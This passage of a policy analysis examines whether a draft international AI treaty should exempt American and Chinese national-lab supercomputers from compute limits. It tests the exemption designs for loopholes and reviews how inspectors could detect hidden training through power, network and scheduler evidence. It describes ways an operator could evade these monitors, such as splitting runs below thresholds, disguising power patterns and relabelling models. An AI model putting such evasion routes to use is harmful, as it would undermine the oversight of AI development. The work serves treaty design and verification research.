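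A second Chinese exascale machine, CNIS, is larger for AI purposes but receives much less attention. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*. It has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, and each accelerator has a 16-bit peak of 470 trillion FLOP/s. CNIS therefore has about 21,400 H100-equivalents, nearly one and a half times Frontier's total. It does not appear to be on the November list, since TOP500 (2026) mentions no big Chinese system other than LineShine.

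Zhou and colleagues used both machines to train an 11.5-billion-parameter model that predicts the forces between atoms, which lets researchers simulate materials and molecules far faster than by solving the quantum equations. The training needs 32-bit numbers and roughly twice the calculation of an ordinary model, because the program must differentiate its results a second time to match the forces. Training sustained 1.2 exaFLOP/s on LineShine and 1.0 on CNIS, or 24 and 36 per cent of their 32-bit peaks. If the draft treaty counted one 32-bit operation as two 16-bit ones, LineShine would pass the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 70 minutes. Both teams of operators evidently know how to run one training job across tens of thousands of processors, although the experiment doesn't prove that either machine could train a language model equally well.

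An earlier experiment did involve very large language models. For BaGuaLu, presented in 2022, researchers at Tsinghua University and partner institutions ran a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters on more than 37 million processor cores of a new Sunway supercomputer. Training sustained just over 1 exaFLOP/s in mixed precision, a speed at which the machine would need about 12 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. The researchers also showed that a model with 174 trillion parameters would fit on the machine. Like the trillion-parameter test on Frontier, BaGuaLu was mainly a test of speed and capacity.

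The Sunway system was another exascale machine that China kept off the TOP500. The list depends on operators to submit results, and many Chinese operators stopped submitting them. A Chinese analyst quoted in Global Times' *China's supercomputer returns to top of global ranking* (2026) attributed the earlier restraint to foreign sanctions and caution about disclosure. LineShine had been in development since 2023 but was "previously unannounced" (TechSpot, 2026) when it entered the list in first place. The two machines in Zhou and colleagues' paper are therefore a minimum for China's exascale capacity. The drafters of a treaty annex could list the American machines from public documents, but they would need a declaration from China to list the Chinese ones.

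Owners of smaller, less famous Chinese systems could also claim the exemption. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a study of how reactor steel ages, describes a 512-node cluster called Tecorigin, which uses Chinese-designed chips suited to AI. Its 16-bit peak is 1.31 exaFLOP/s, equivalent to about 1,300 H100s. Because reactor simulations are among its uses, the owner could call it a scientific supercomputer with some justification, but at 30 per cent utilisation it could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

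### Why a US exemption invites an equal Chinese claim

The draft treaty gives the United States and China matching obligations, so China would have little reason to accept monitoring of LineShine if El Capitan ran unmonitored. Both governments could argue that their machine serves science and national security and that foreign inspectors would learn secrets from it.

The United States would find it particularly hard to reject China's claim to the same exemption because of its own sanctions. In April 2021 the Commerce Department restricted exports to seven Chinese supercomputing organisations for supporting military modernisation, according to a notice cited in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). One was the Shenzhen centre that now runs LineShine. Washington would therefore be seeking an exemption for El Capitan because it does weapons work, after sanctioning Chinese centres for the same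 kind of work. Secrecy doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since El Capitan is on a classified network.

The two sides could also disagree about what "equal" means. If each named its existing machines, the United States would exempt about 113,000 H100-equivalents in Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, and China about 32,000 in LineShine and CNIS. China might then ask to build up to the American total. With 113,000 H100-equivalents in one cluster at 30 per cent utilisation, it could repeat GPT-4's training run in about a week.

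If the treaty instead exempted a category of machine, both countries could increase their totals. Lux, Equinox and Solstice would raise the American figure to about 400,000 H100-equivalents, and China could match it with new centres that it also described as scientific. Each government would then have a large, lawful reserve of hardware in case the other broke the agreement. Fixing the size of the exempt machines would limit this, but the United States would have to give up its planned upgrades.

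The United States could reply that researchers publish the results of their work on Frontier and Aurora, and that both machines are open to foreign researchers. This fairly distinguishes them from CNIS, but it would support an exemption only for open scientific machines, and El Capitan is not one. It would also strengthen the claims of Switzerland, Germany and Japan. An exemption based on nuclear-weapons simulation would exclude those three countries but cover Britain, France and China, which also use supercomputers to maintain warheads without explosive tests.

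## Drafting an exemption and testing it for loopholes

The United States would want an exemption for El Capitan mainly to keep foreign inspectors out of a classified building. Users of Frontier and Aurora would want one mainly to train large scientific AI models.

### The case for an exemption and the case against

The scientific case for an exemption is that some simulations can't run anywhere else. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that El Capitan and Venado, a machine at Los Alamos, can model nuclear reactions, decaying materials and weapons effects at unmatched scales. These simulations produce data that no experiment has produced. AI can help design them, but running them still requires the laboratories' own machines.

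The defence case for an exemption concerns nuclear testing. *NNSA partners with HPE and NVIDIA for two new supercomputers* (Salem, 2025) reports that the planned Mission machine will use research from US tests before the 1992 moratorium, so that NNSA can study the stockpile without a new critical test. If a treaty shut such machines down, the government would lose much of its substitute for explosive testing, and pressure to resume tests would probably grow.

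Both arguments support letting simulations continue, but neither justifies letting a laboratory train a language model above the cap. Weather models such as AERIS are a harder case because training them is part of the scientific work.

The opposing view is that a cap should have no exceptions. An earlier treaty proposal would have let a Multinational AGI Consortium, an international body set up to build AI as capable as people, train above the cap that bound everyone else. One critic argued that if the cap is low enough to exceed safely, governments will want to exceed it for their own critical projects. But if exceeding it might be dangerous, the critic said, the same danger applies to the consortium, because an AI can escape control whoever built it. The critic added that people can accept a ban that binds everyone, but not one that exempts a supposedly more responsible group.

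The critic was objecting to a body that would build what the treaty was meant to prevent. That objection applies fully to a laboratory that wants to train a general language model above the cap, but barely applies to a warhead simulation, which can't produce an AI of any kind. The point about fairness is harder to dismiss, because an outsider can't tell whether a secret machine is running simulations or training an AI.

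### What the draft treaty already allows

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows exemptions for some activities, but not for any machine or owner. Under Article IV, its technical body may approve carve-outs for work that the body's director-general considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Weather models would be natural candidates. A carve-out can allow a training run above 10^24 FLOP under the body's oversight, and it can also create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

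The United States and China could each veto an exemption under this draft. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead requires a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council. Ten members could approve a weather model on Aurora over China's objection, or one on LineShine over a US objection.

Article VIII of the later draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The earlier version has no such clause. But Article VIII covers only research, and does not lift the compute limits in Article IV. Training a climate model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore be permitted as research but prohibited as a training run, unless it were also exempted from those limits.

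Article VII, on monitoring, lets the technical body restrict a cluster's speed, number formats or network links so that inspectors can more easily tell training from permitted work. Inspection may also vary with how likely a cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might get more automated checks and fewer visits from foreigners.

The accompanying notes give the example of military and intelligence data centres whose work is unrelated to AI. El Capitan is just as sensitive, but its operators use it for AI, so the two criteria conflict. Scher and colleagues concede that treating sites differently could make the agreement less viable "if it is viewed as unfair". If no available method gives enough assurance about a cluster, Article VII requires its operator to switch the chips off.

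### Seven designs and their best cases

Allowing no exemption is the simplest rule, and it treats every country alike. Koopmanschap and Barten expect continuous monitoring in a controlled facility to be technically sufficient, since a single switch can cut the power if monitoring leaves doubts. However, their study doesn't cover disputes over sovereignty, which would probably determine what happens to El Capitan. Full inclusion with lighter inspection keeps the same limits on training but is less intrusive for a classified site, and it is the design closest to Article VII.

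An exemption that lists named machines is easy to check, because each entry can state the exact hardware. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the warships its parties had to scrap and required them to notify each other when they replaced a ship. An exemption by owner or purpose, such as "government laboratories" or "stockpile simulation", needs no renegotiation when a laboratory buys a new machine, which would appeal to a weapons agency that plans its purchases years ahead.

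Exempting only non-AI work would protect simulation without allowing any extra training. A licence that limits job size would suit laboratories that already allocate computing time in node-hours, and users would know the limit before they started. Physical changes, such as disabling number formats or slowing links, would depend least on what the operator declares.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also discusses excluding hardware that can't do a large training run, but none of the three machines would qualify.

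The table rates the seven designs against six ways an exemption could fail, assuming a government that looks for the easiest way around the rule. "Holds" means the design would probably prevent that failure.

| Design | Diversion | Relabelling | Upgrades | Post-training | Unequal benefit | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | holds | holds | holds | partly | holds | partly |
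| Named machines | fails | fails | holds | fails | partly | fails |
| Owner or purpose | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Non-AI work only | partly | holds | fails | partly | partly | fails |
| Licence with job limits | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly | fails |
| Physical changes | partly | holds | partly | fails | partly | partly |
| Inclusion with lighter inspection | partly | holds | holds | partly | partly | partly |

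### Diversion and annual usage totals

A treaty might ask a laboratory to report only how much of each year a machine spent on AI. That would not reveal a prohibited run. At 30 per cent utilisation, El Capitan could perform

4.37 × 10^19 × 0.30 × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds = 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP

in a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore take 0.24 per cent of the machine's year, which is 21 hours on all of it or about 18 days on a twentieth of its nodes. The share would be 0.20 per cent for Aurora and 0.73 per cent for Frontier.

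If the laboratory rounded its figures to the nearest per cent, one such run would not show up. Repairs and breakdowns can also change a machine's availability by several per cent from year to year. Five per cent of El Capitan's year is enough to repeat GPT-4's training run, so even a run that large could be mistaken for extra downtime.

A limit on each job is more precise, but it would interfere with ordinary simulations. One El Capitan node has a 16-bit peak of 3.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s. To guarantee that no job could exceed the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, even at peak speed, the treaty would have to limit every job to about 700 node-hours. The tin particle simulation that Hill presented used 2,048 nodes, so it would have to end after 21 minutes. If the laboratory could use 8-bit arithmetic, the node-hour limit would have to be half as high.

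A per-job limit based on the ban at 10^24 FLOP would be about 71,000 node-hours, or 35 hours on 2,048 nodes. Many simulations could run within that limit. But training can be split across jobs, as Huginn's developers did over 21 separate sessions, so the limit would have to cover all the jobs in a project. On Frontier, the equivalent limit would be 181,000 node-hours, well below the roughly one million that an average INCITE project may get.

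A node-hour limit would therefore work better as a trigger for further scrutiny than as a prohibition. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using training thresholds as this kind of filter. A laboratory could continue a large simulation past the limit once it had shown that the project was not training a model.

### Disabled number formats and slower links

A treaty could require a laboratory to disable 16-bit and 8-bit number formats, because AI training mostly uses shorter numbers than simulation does. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which only two include limits on speed or precision, while five include limits on bandwidth or latency.

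Models can also be trained with 64-bit numbers, but training is slower and takes more memory. The table shows how long each machine would need for 10^24 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation.

| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| With 16-bit arithmetic | 2.7 days | 17 hours | 21 hours |
| With 64-bit arithmetic only | 21 days | 12 days | 14 days |

The restriction would delay a prohibited run by 11 to 19 days. On Frontier and El Capitan, the 64-bit times could be about half as long, because AMD rates its chips' matrix circuits at roughly twice the 64-bit speeds used here. The delay would also be shorter if the laboratory could keep using 32-bit numbers, which many scientific programs need.

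Disabling the small formats would slow the AI model inside El Capitan's fusion simulations, as well as simulations that do their rough calculations in 16 bits and correct them in 64. If software alone disabled the formats, the operator could presumably turn them back on. Disabling them permanently would protect the treaty better but reduce the value of a very expensive machine.

Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth than running a finished model. Low-bandwidth cables could therefore prevent a commercial data centre from training new models while still letting it serve its customers. But simulations also need fast links, so links slow enough to stop training on El Capitan would probably ruin many of the simulations the exemption was meant to protect.

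Developers may also learn to train with less communication. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that better distributed training methods could make even small clusters useful for large runs when combined. A link limit chosen for 2025 training software could then fail even if the machine stayed the same. But if the links between nodes stopped working entirely, a single El Capitan node would need 2.7 years to perform 10^23 FLOP.

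### Relabelled models and replaced hardware

A laboratory could call a general language model a scientific one. AuroraGPT is for scientists, but a language model that can explain a chemistry paper may also be able to write software. Article VIII's test is whether research advances general cognitive capabilities, which fits this problem better than a test based on the project's name or owner. But nobody can be sure before training a model what it will be able to do.

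The size of a training run is a clue to whether a "scientific" language model was trained mostly on scientific text. By the common guideline of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^24 FLOP would train a model with 91 billion parameters on about 1.8 trillion tokens, seven times as much text as the FORGE project collected from scientific articles. The training data for a model of that size would probably include a great deal of general web text, and an inspector could ask to see the list of sources. Size will be a less useful clue if Argonne reaches its goal of more than 20 trillion tokens of scientific text and data.

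A model that produces only temperatures, winds and pressures is easier to classify. An exemption could specify the allowed inputs and outputs, so that a model would lose it if text were added to either. For models of proteins or viruses, the treaty would also need an assessment of how dangerous they are.

An exemption based on purpose would let simulation and AI support each other outside the treaty. According to the American Institute of Physics, Oak Ridge's future Discovery machine will generate and analyse data that will speed the training of scientific AI models. Generating such data would count as simulation. The laboratory could then use the data to train a model on another machine, or on the same one at night.

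Upgrades are easier to control. If Lawrence Livermore replaced El Capitan's 44,544 accelerators one for one with chips as fast as Nvidia's Blackwells, the machine would grow from 44,200 to about 113,000 H100-equivalents, as many as all three machines combined have today. Its name, building and number of accelerators would stay the same.

A named list should therefore specify the accelerators' model and serial numbers, and a change to either should end the exemption. The draft treaty already requires 14 days' notice and approval for moving AI chips, which would reveal a large upgrade unless the exemption also covered deliveries. Some tolerance for repairs would be sensible. El Capitan has already grown by one cabinet, apparently a former test system, and few people would call that a breach.

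### Post-training of open-weight models

Any exemption that covers training would be most dangerous for post-training, because most of the training has already been done in a published model. El Capitan could reach the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 2.1 hours, or 0.024 per cent of a year. Using only 64-bit arithmetic, it would still need only about a day and a half.

The draft also seems to have a gap even without an exemption. It requires no approval for a run below 10^22 FLOP and has no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A laboratory could post-train a published model a hundred times, using slightly less than 10^22 FLOP each time, and reach almost 10^24 FLOP in total. El Capitan would finish each run in about 13 minutes. An inspector could argue that the series was one training run, but a rule to that effect would make the treaty clearer.

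The best remedy is to count training by model. All training of a model after the treaty takes effect, on any machine, would count towards one total, as would the training of any later version made from it. The rule would also have to cover merged models, because a laboratory could train several copies separately and then average their parameters. De Haan and colleagues made AstroSage by averaging the parameters of two models in this way.

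A limit on machine size would do little here, since 16 Frontier nodes were enough to modify Meta's 405-billion-parameter model.

### Unequal benefit between states

A US export rule, since withdrawn, capped the computing power that countries could import but exempted some of them. R&D World reports that close allies such as Japan and most NATO members could import unlimited AI chips. About 120 other countries, including India and Israel, could each import chips with a combined Total Processing Performance of 790 million through 2027. This is about 50,000 H100s, so Aurora alone would have exceeded one country's allowance. An Nvidia executive called the rule "misguided".

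The rule also required a trusted cloud provider from an exempt country to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in exempt countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one capped country, according to *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, an article by the law firm Steptoe. A treaty could similarly limit exempt machines to a small share of each state's AI chips. But the United States has far more chips than China, so the same percentage would give it a much larger exempt reserve.

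An equal ceiling in H100-equivalents would be easier for China to accept. Under a ceiling of 45,000, the United States could exempt only El Capitan, while China could exempt both LineShine and CNIS with about 12,600 to spare. Countries without such supercomputers would gain nothing from either rule, so they might want access to the open machines in return for their consent.

### Withdrawal and breakout

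A state that leaves the draft treaty must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must move its covered clusters out of its territory and into approved control, or disable them permanently. The United States would have to give up El Capitan, and China would lose LineShine. Neither government seems likely to comply, particularly if it was leaving because relations had broken down.

A state could also break out without notice. Scher and colleagues calculate breakout times for 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation. On those optimistic assumptions, El Capitan would reach 10^24 FLOP in 6.4 hours, compared with 21 hours for 16-bit arithmetic at 30 per cent utilisation. The treaty's dispute process gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Even at the slower rate, El Capitan could complete 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP in five days, nearly as much as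 was used to train Apertus.

The laboratory machines would not shorten a country's breakout time by much while large commercial clusters existed. Colossus 2 has 33 times El Capitan's throughput and could reach 10^24 FLOP in under 40 minutes. An exempt machine is dangerous because its owner could start a training run in secret. At a monitored commercial site, inspectors might see the run begin and warn their governments, even if they couldn't stop it.

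Scher and colleagues suggest stronger barriers to withdrawal, including switches that would let American and Chinese officials permanently shut off each other's clusters. This might work for commercial data centres, but the United States would be very unlikely to give China a switch for the machine that checks its nuclear warheads, and China would probably refuse to give the United States one for the same reason. The draft's other suggestions, such as chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working, are open to the same objection.

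### Exemptions in existing treaties

Other treaties have had to permit a small amount of something dangerous. The closest parallel to an exemption for El Capitan is the rule for naval reactor fuel. Under the standard International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons opens its nuclear material to inspection. Paragraph 14 lets the state withdraw some of this material from inspection for a permitted military use, in practice submarine fuel.

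The state must promise not to use the fuel for weapons, tell the agency its total quantity and composition, and put it back under inspection when the military use ends. The agency does not receive classified information about the submarine. Australia and Brazil have opened talks on what would be the first such arrangements.

For El Capitan, the United States could similarly declare the hardware and keep the work secret. But diversion would be harder to detect than it is with fuel, because inspectors can measure returned fuel and notice if some is missing, while an accelerator is unchanged after a day of training a prohibited model.

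The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a stricter approach. Each state may keep small amounts of the most dangerous agents for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, up to one tonne in total. It must make most of its supply in a "single small-scale facility", where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres and production lines may not be set up for continuous operation. International inspectors visit the site.

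This gives every state the same allowance, and the small vessels make it hard to produce a militarily useful stock quickly. El Capitan is too large for a similar rule. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation, which might give other governments time to react, but El Capitan is 44 times that size.

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, exempts "essential uses". A use qualifies only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for society, and has no feasible alternative. A government nominates the use, experts assess it, and the parties approve a quantity for a limited time. Asthma inhalers were the best-known case, and the approved amounts fell as manufacturers switched to other propellants.

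El Capitan's stockpile simulations would have a good case for exemption under such a test as long as the United States wanted to avoid explosive testing. The case for a large language model for scientists would be weaker, because published and commercial models can already do some of the same work. The time limit is also useful because the owner must justify the exemption again, rather than other states having to argue for its removal.

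### A draft clause

A clause for the draft treaty could combine several of these rules:

1. Each party may list machines with a combined 16-bit peak of up to 45,000 H100-equivalents. The list states the model, number and serial numbers of their accelerators.
2. A party may keep secret the content of any work on a listed machine that does not optimise an AI's parameters. All training on the machine remains subject to the treaty's limits.
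3. All training of one model after the treaty takes effect, including its later and merged versions, counts as one run.
4. A listing ends if the party adds accelerators or replaces them with a different model, unless the other party has agreed in advance.
5. A listing expires after three years unless both parties renew it.
6. If a party gives notice of withdrawal, its listings end at once. It must then admit inspectors to the machines or switch them off.

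The United States would probably list El Capitan and put Frontier and Aurora under ordinary monitoring, with exceptions for large weather models. The three-year term matches the draft treaty's review conferences, but it would give China a regular chance to threaten a machine that American stockpile work depends on. A longer term would reduce that leverage but leave an outdated exemption in place for longer. The sixth rule would help only against a state that announced it was leaving.

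The second rule is the hardest to enforce because inspectors would have to confirm that a classified job was a simulation without learning what it simulated.

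## Verifying that an exempt machine does no prohibited training

The locations, chips and power use of Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan are public, so the difficulty for inspectors would be finding out what the machines compute. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute treaty into three problems: finding hidden chips, tracking newly made ones, and preventing "escape", which is when a monitored facility breaks the rules. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits get stricter, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. At the three laboratories, the main problem would be escape.

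Koopmanschap and Barten rely on continuous monitoring, backed by the ability to shut the machine down, to prevent escape. This requires physical access to the chips, which would be possible at Frontier but probably not at El Capitan. They also leave open whether outside measurements can always make up for missing security features on older chips.

### How much machine time inspectors must account for

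*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the entries, and the operator then shows that the unchecked time is too short for a violation.

El Capitan is so fast that inspectors would have to account for more than 99.7 per cent of its time each year to rule out a prohibited training run. The draft treaty limits a training run to 10^24 FLOP, which the machine could perform in 236,000 of its roughly 98 million annual node-hours at 30 per cent utilisation. If 1 per cent of its time remained unexplained, that would be enough for a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

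No single kind of evidence can do this. The table compares seven.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler records | Which project used which nodes, and for how long | What the program did | Projects, users and working patterns |
| Declared code | Whether the program trains a model, and of what kind | Whether this code is what ran | The whole method, including any secrets in it |
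| Number-format counters | How much arithmetic used 16 or 64 bits | The purpose of the arithmetic | A little about the numerical method |
| Power measurements | When chips are working and, in some tests, whether they are training | What a model is learning | The timing of work and, at high resolution, details of the program |
| Network measurements | How much data nodes exchange, and in what pattern | What the data means | The structure of a job, or its data if inspectors record the contents |
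| Reruns of declared jobs | Whether a job gives the declared result | Jobs that nobody declared | Code and data, at the site of the rerun |
| Resident inspectors and cameras | Whether anyone has moved or changed the hardware | What the chips calculate | The building, its staff and their routines |

### Records, code and reruns

Inspectors could start with the records of the scheduler, the program that queues jobs and assigns nodes to them, because these records cover every job. El Capitan's scheduler is called Flux, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The operator controls the records, so inspectors would need to check them against independent evidence, such as power meter readings. A node listed as idle should not draw full power.

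Inspectors could rule out most projects by size alone. A project on Frontier needs about 600,000 node-hours to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation, and the machine has about 82 million node-hours a year. At most 136 projects a year could reach the limit, few enough for a small team to examine one by one. Up to about 13,600 could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors would need an automatic way to sort them.

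The most direct way to learn whether a program trains a model is to read its code. The code would also show inspectors whether the model predicts text or temperatures, which matters if the treaty exempts weather models. They would still have to confirm that the code they read was the code that ran. The operator could record a digital fingerprint of the program file at the start of each job, but someone would have to make sure the software recorded the fingerprints accurately.

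Counters on the chips can show which number formats a job uses. A job done almost entirely in 64-bit arithmetic is unlikely to be language-model training, which would be many times slower that way. But 16-bit arithmetic doesn't prove that a job is training, because some simulations use it too. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a 2026 study of power measurements, points out that such counters have a more general weakness because they are part of hardware that the operator controls.

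Reruns test the declarations themselves. Inspectors choose some jobs at random, repeat all or part of each one, and compare the results. Huginn's training on Frontier, for example, took 21 sessions. If a laboratory had declared those sessions as simulations and inspectors reran 5 per cent of all jobs, the chance of picking at least one would be

1 − 0.95^21 ≈ 66 per cent.

A run of 10^24 FLOP in sessions of the same size would take about 124 sessions, and the chance would be more than 99 per cent.

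Rerunning 5 per cent of Frontier's work in full would occupy about 470 Frontier nodes all year. Repeating only a short stretch of each job would take much less computing time. A rerun's results might also differ slightly from the original's, because parallel programs can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so inspectors would have to agree on a tolerance.

The reruns would need a site that both sides trusted not to leak code or data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. Such a centre might work for Frontier's open science, but the United States would not send it a warhead code.

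Network records could help show that the declarations are complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method meant to let an operator prove that a cluster ran no undeclared job, by recording the data that enters and leaves it. The method doesn't show whether a declared job is permitted, and it doesn't cover hardware outside the cluster.

Traffic between nodes might also reveal the type of job. Training regularly combines data from all the nodes, whereas many simulations mainly exchange data between neighbouring nodes. But some simulations also send data between all the nodes, so this pattern alone would not prove that a job was training.

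### Experiments that identify jobs from measurements

Researchers have tried to recognise jobs automatically from hardware readings. Their results are good on a single chip, but no experiment described here tests whether an inspector could distinguish language-model training from scientific AI on a machine like Frontier.

The largest collection of labelled jobs comes from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides data on 3,430 training jobs covering 26 types of neural network. The data include seven readings from each GPU, among them power, temperature and memory use, at a rate of about nine times a second.

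Tang and colleagues took one minute of readings from each GPU and reduced it to 28 numbers describing how the readings varied together. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify the network from these numbers. It was right 93 per cent of the time with a minute from the middle of the job but 82 per cent with the first minute, possibly because different programs load their data in similar ways.

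This accuracy may overstate how well the program would classify unfamiliar jobs. A job on several GPUs contributed several sets of readings, so the data included far more sets than jobs. If readings from one job were in both the training and test data, the program could score well by recognising a job it had already seen.

The MIT test also differed from an inspection because every labelled job was AI training, so the program never had to tell training from simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites classifiers trained on MIT Supercloud data as 95 per cent accurate at identifying AI training. If that figure comes from the labelled jobs, it measures how well a program tells one neural network from another.

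The MIT data includes some scientific AI. Two of the network types, SchNet and DimeNet, predict the properties of molecules, and two others, BERT and DistilBERT, are small language models. But graph networks, including SchNet and DimeNet, make up less than 4 per cent of the jobs, so a program could misclassify all of them and still score above 90 per cent overall.

An external sensor avoids the need to trust the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200, a newer variant of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data.

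In the experiment, training was recognisable mainly by a brief drop in current when the chip updated the model's parameters. The current drops because this step depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. The non-AI tasks included Fourier transforms, sorting and matrix multiplication. Simulations use such operations, but the experiment did not include a complete simulation, which combines many of them with pauses and communication.

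At the monitoring threshold, a classifier with 97 per cent accuracy would still get about 400 of 13,600 Frontier projects wrong each year, and inspectors would have to check those in some other way. At the 10^24 FLOP limit, the same error rate would mean about four mistakes.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of prohibited work. A program learns the pattern of a GPU's supply current during declared work and raises an alarm when the current departs from that pattern. Kimpson trained it on recordings made while the GPU ran a small language model, which read prompts and generated text, and while the GPU was idle. In a later test, the program detected all 188 periods of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

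This method depends on complete and honest recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor sounded an alarm almost the whole time the chip was idle. An inspector would notice that mistake, but a corrupted recording can make the monitor miss training without any visible sign. Inspectors can guard against some of these failures by regularly testing the monitor on known training work.

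The method would be hard to use on Frontier because researchers constantly bring new or modified programs, each of which could set off an alarm. El Capitan probably runs a smaller and more stable set of weapons codes. But inspectors would have to be sure that each recording showed only a permitted code, and they couldn't read the code to check.

The false-alarm rate would also need to fall, or inspectors would have to combine alarms from many chips. At one false alarm per 8.8 chip-hours, El Capitan's 44,544 accelerators would produce about 5,000 an hour. A real training run would cause alarms on many nodes in the same job, which would help inspectors distinguish it from isolated errors.

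Inspectors might not need a probe on every node. If a run used a twentieth of El Capitan's nodes, chosen independently of the probes' positions, the chance that 100 randomly placed probes would all miss it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. Fitting the probes could be awkward, because the H200 in these experiments was a plug-in card with its own supply cables, while the accelerators in Frontier and El Capitan are mounted on the nodes' circuit boards.

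### Power measurements for a whole facility

A meter on a building's electricity supply would be less intrusive than thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated data. During training, chips alternate between calculating at high power and exchanging results at lower power, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. This rhythm drifts as hardware warms up or slows down, and their program tracks the drift.

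The program detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator wasn't hiding them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needed only two readings a second. The program did worse when the operator tried to disguise the rhythm, but over a day it still caught at least 87 per cent of runs. In small tests, training an equally good model under the most effective disguise also took roughly two to four times as much computing.

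These percentages are for separating training from inference, which has no steady rhythm. For a supercomputer, separating training from simulation matters more. Kimpson and colleagues found that other loads with a similar cycle also trigger the program, and many simulations alternate between calculation and communication at every time step. An alarm at Frontier or El Capitan could mean only that a physics code was taking about a second per step.

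The simulated data centre also devoted 90 per cent of its variable power to one job. Frontier often runs many jobs at once, so the regular power swings from a training run on a twentieth of the machine would be much fainter at the building's meter. Separate meters for each cabinet would make them easier to detect. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) used rack-level power readings at a Californian supercomputing centre to identify benchmark programs, and tested how recognition changed when several jobs shared a rack. The study was meant to help administrators spot misuse and did not test a deceptive operator.

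*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate or molecular simulation. As of April 2026, it had found no published false-alarm rates for such detection. Kimpson and colleagues have since reported some, but these are based on simulated data and are mainly for distinguishing training from inference.

*Minos* (2026) profiles a mix of jobs closer to that on a national machine: physical simulations, the scientific AI programs DeePMD and OpenFold, and training of a language model with 7 billion parameters. It gives the same broad label, "Mixed", to a materials simulation and both scientific AI programs, although their finer labels differ. *Minos* groups jobs to help operators manage power, so it doesn't test how often an inspector would mistake one kind of job for another.

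The experiments suggest that measurements could eventually show whether a machine is training a model, but are much less likely to show what the model is for. The weather model AERIS, for example, trains in much the same way as a language model. If a treaty exempted one and limited the other, inspectors would probably have to look at the code or the data. The methods would also need testing on AMD and Intel accelerators, because the MIT jobs and both single-chip experiments used Nvidia hardware.

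### US safeguards on exported supercomputers

The United States has tried to police the use of supercomputers before. In the 1980s and 1990s, it made some foreign sales conditional on safeguards because it worried that buyers would use the machines to design nuclear weapons or missiles.

India was an early case of safeguards on a US supercomputer. It wanted the machine to forecast the monsoon, and the two governments reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, after a year of deadlock, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. India's National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) received a single-processor Cray X-MP/14 and dedicated it in March 1989, according to the centre's own account. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the machine remained under direct US security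 until 1994. The US government also prohibited its use for space and nuclear research.

The restrictions stopped at least some unauthorised work. Stuart Auerbach's March 1993 news story, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), cites an Indian newspaper report that engineers were turned away when they tried to use the weather machine for a combat aircraft and missiles. Cray, the manufacturer, presented this as proof that the safeguards worked. The incident is good evidence that the guards could refuse an open request, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed an authorised user running unauthorised work.

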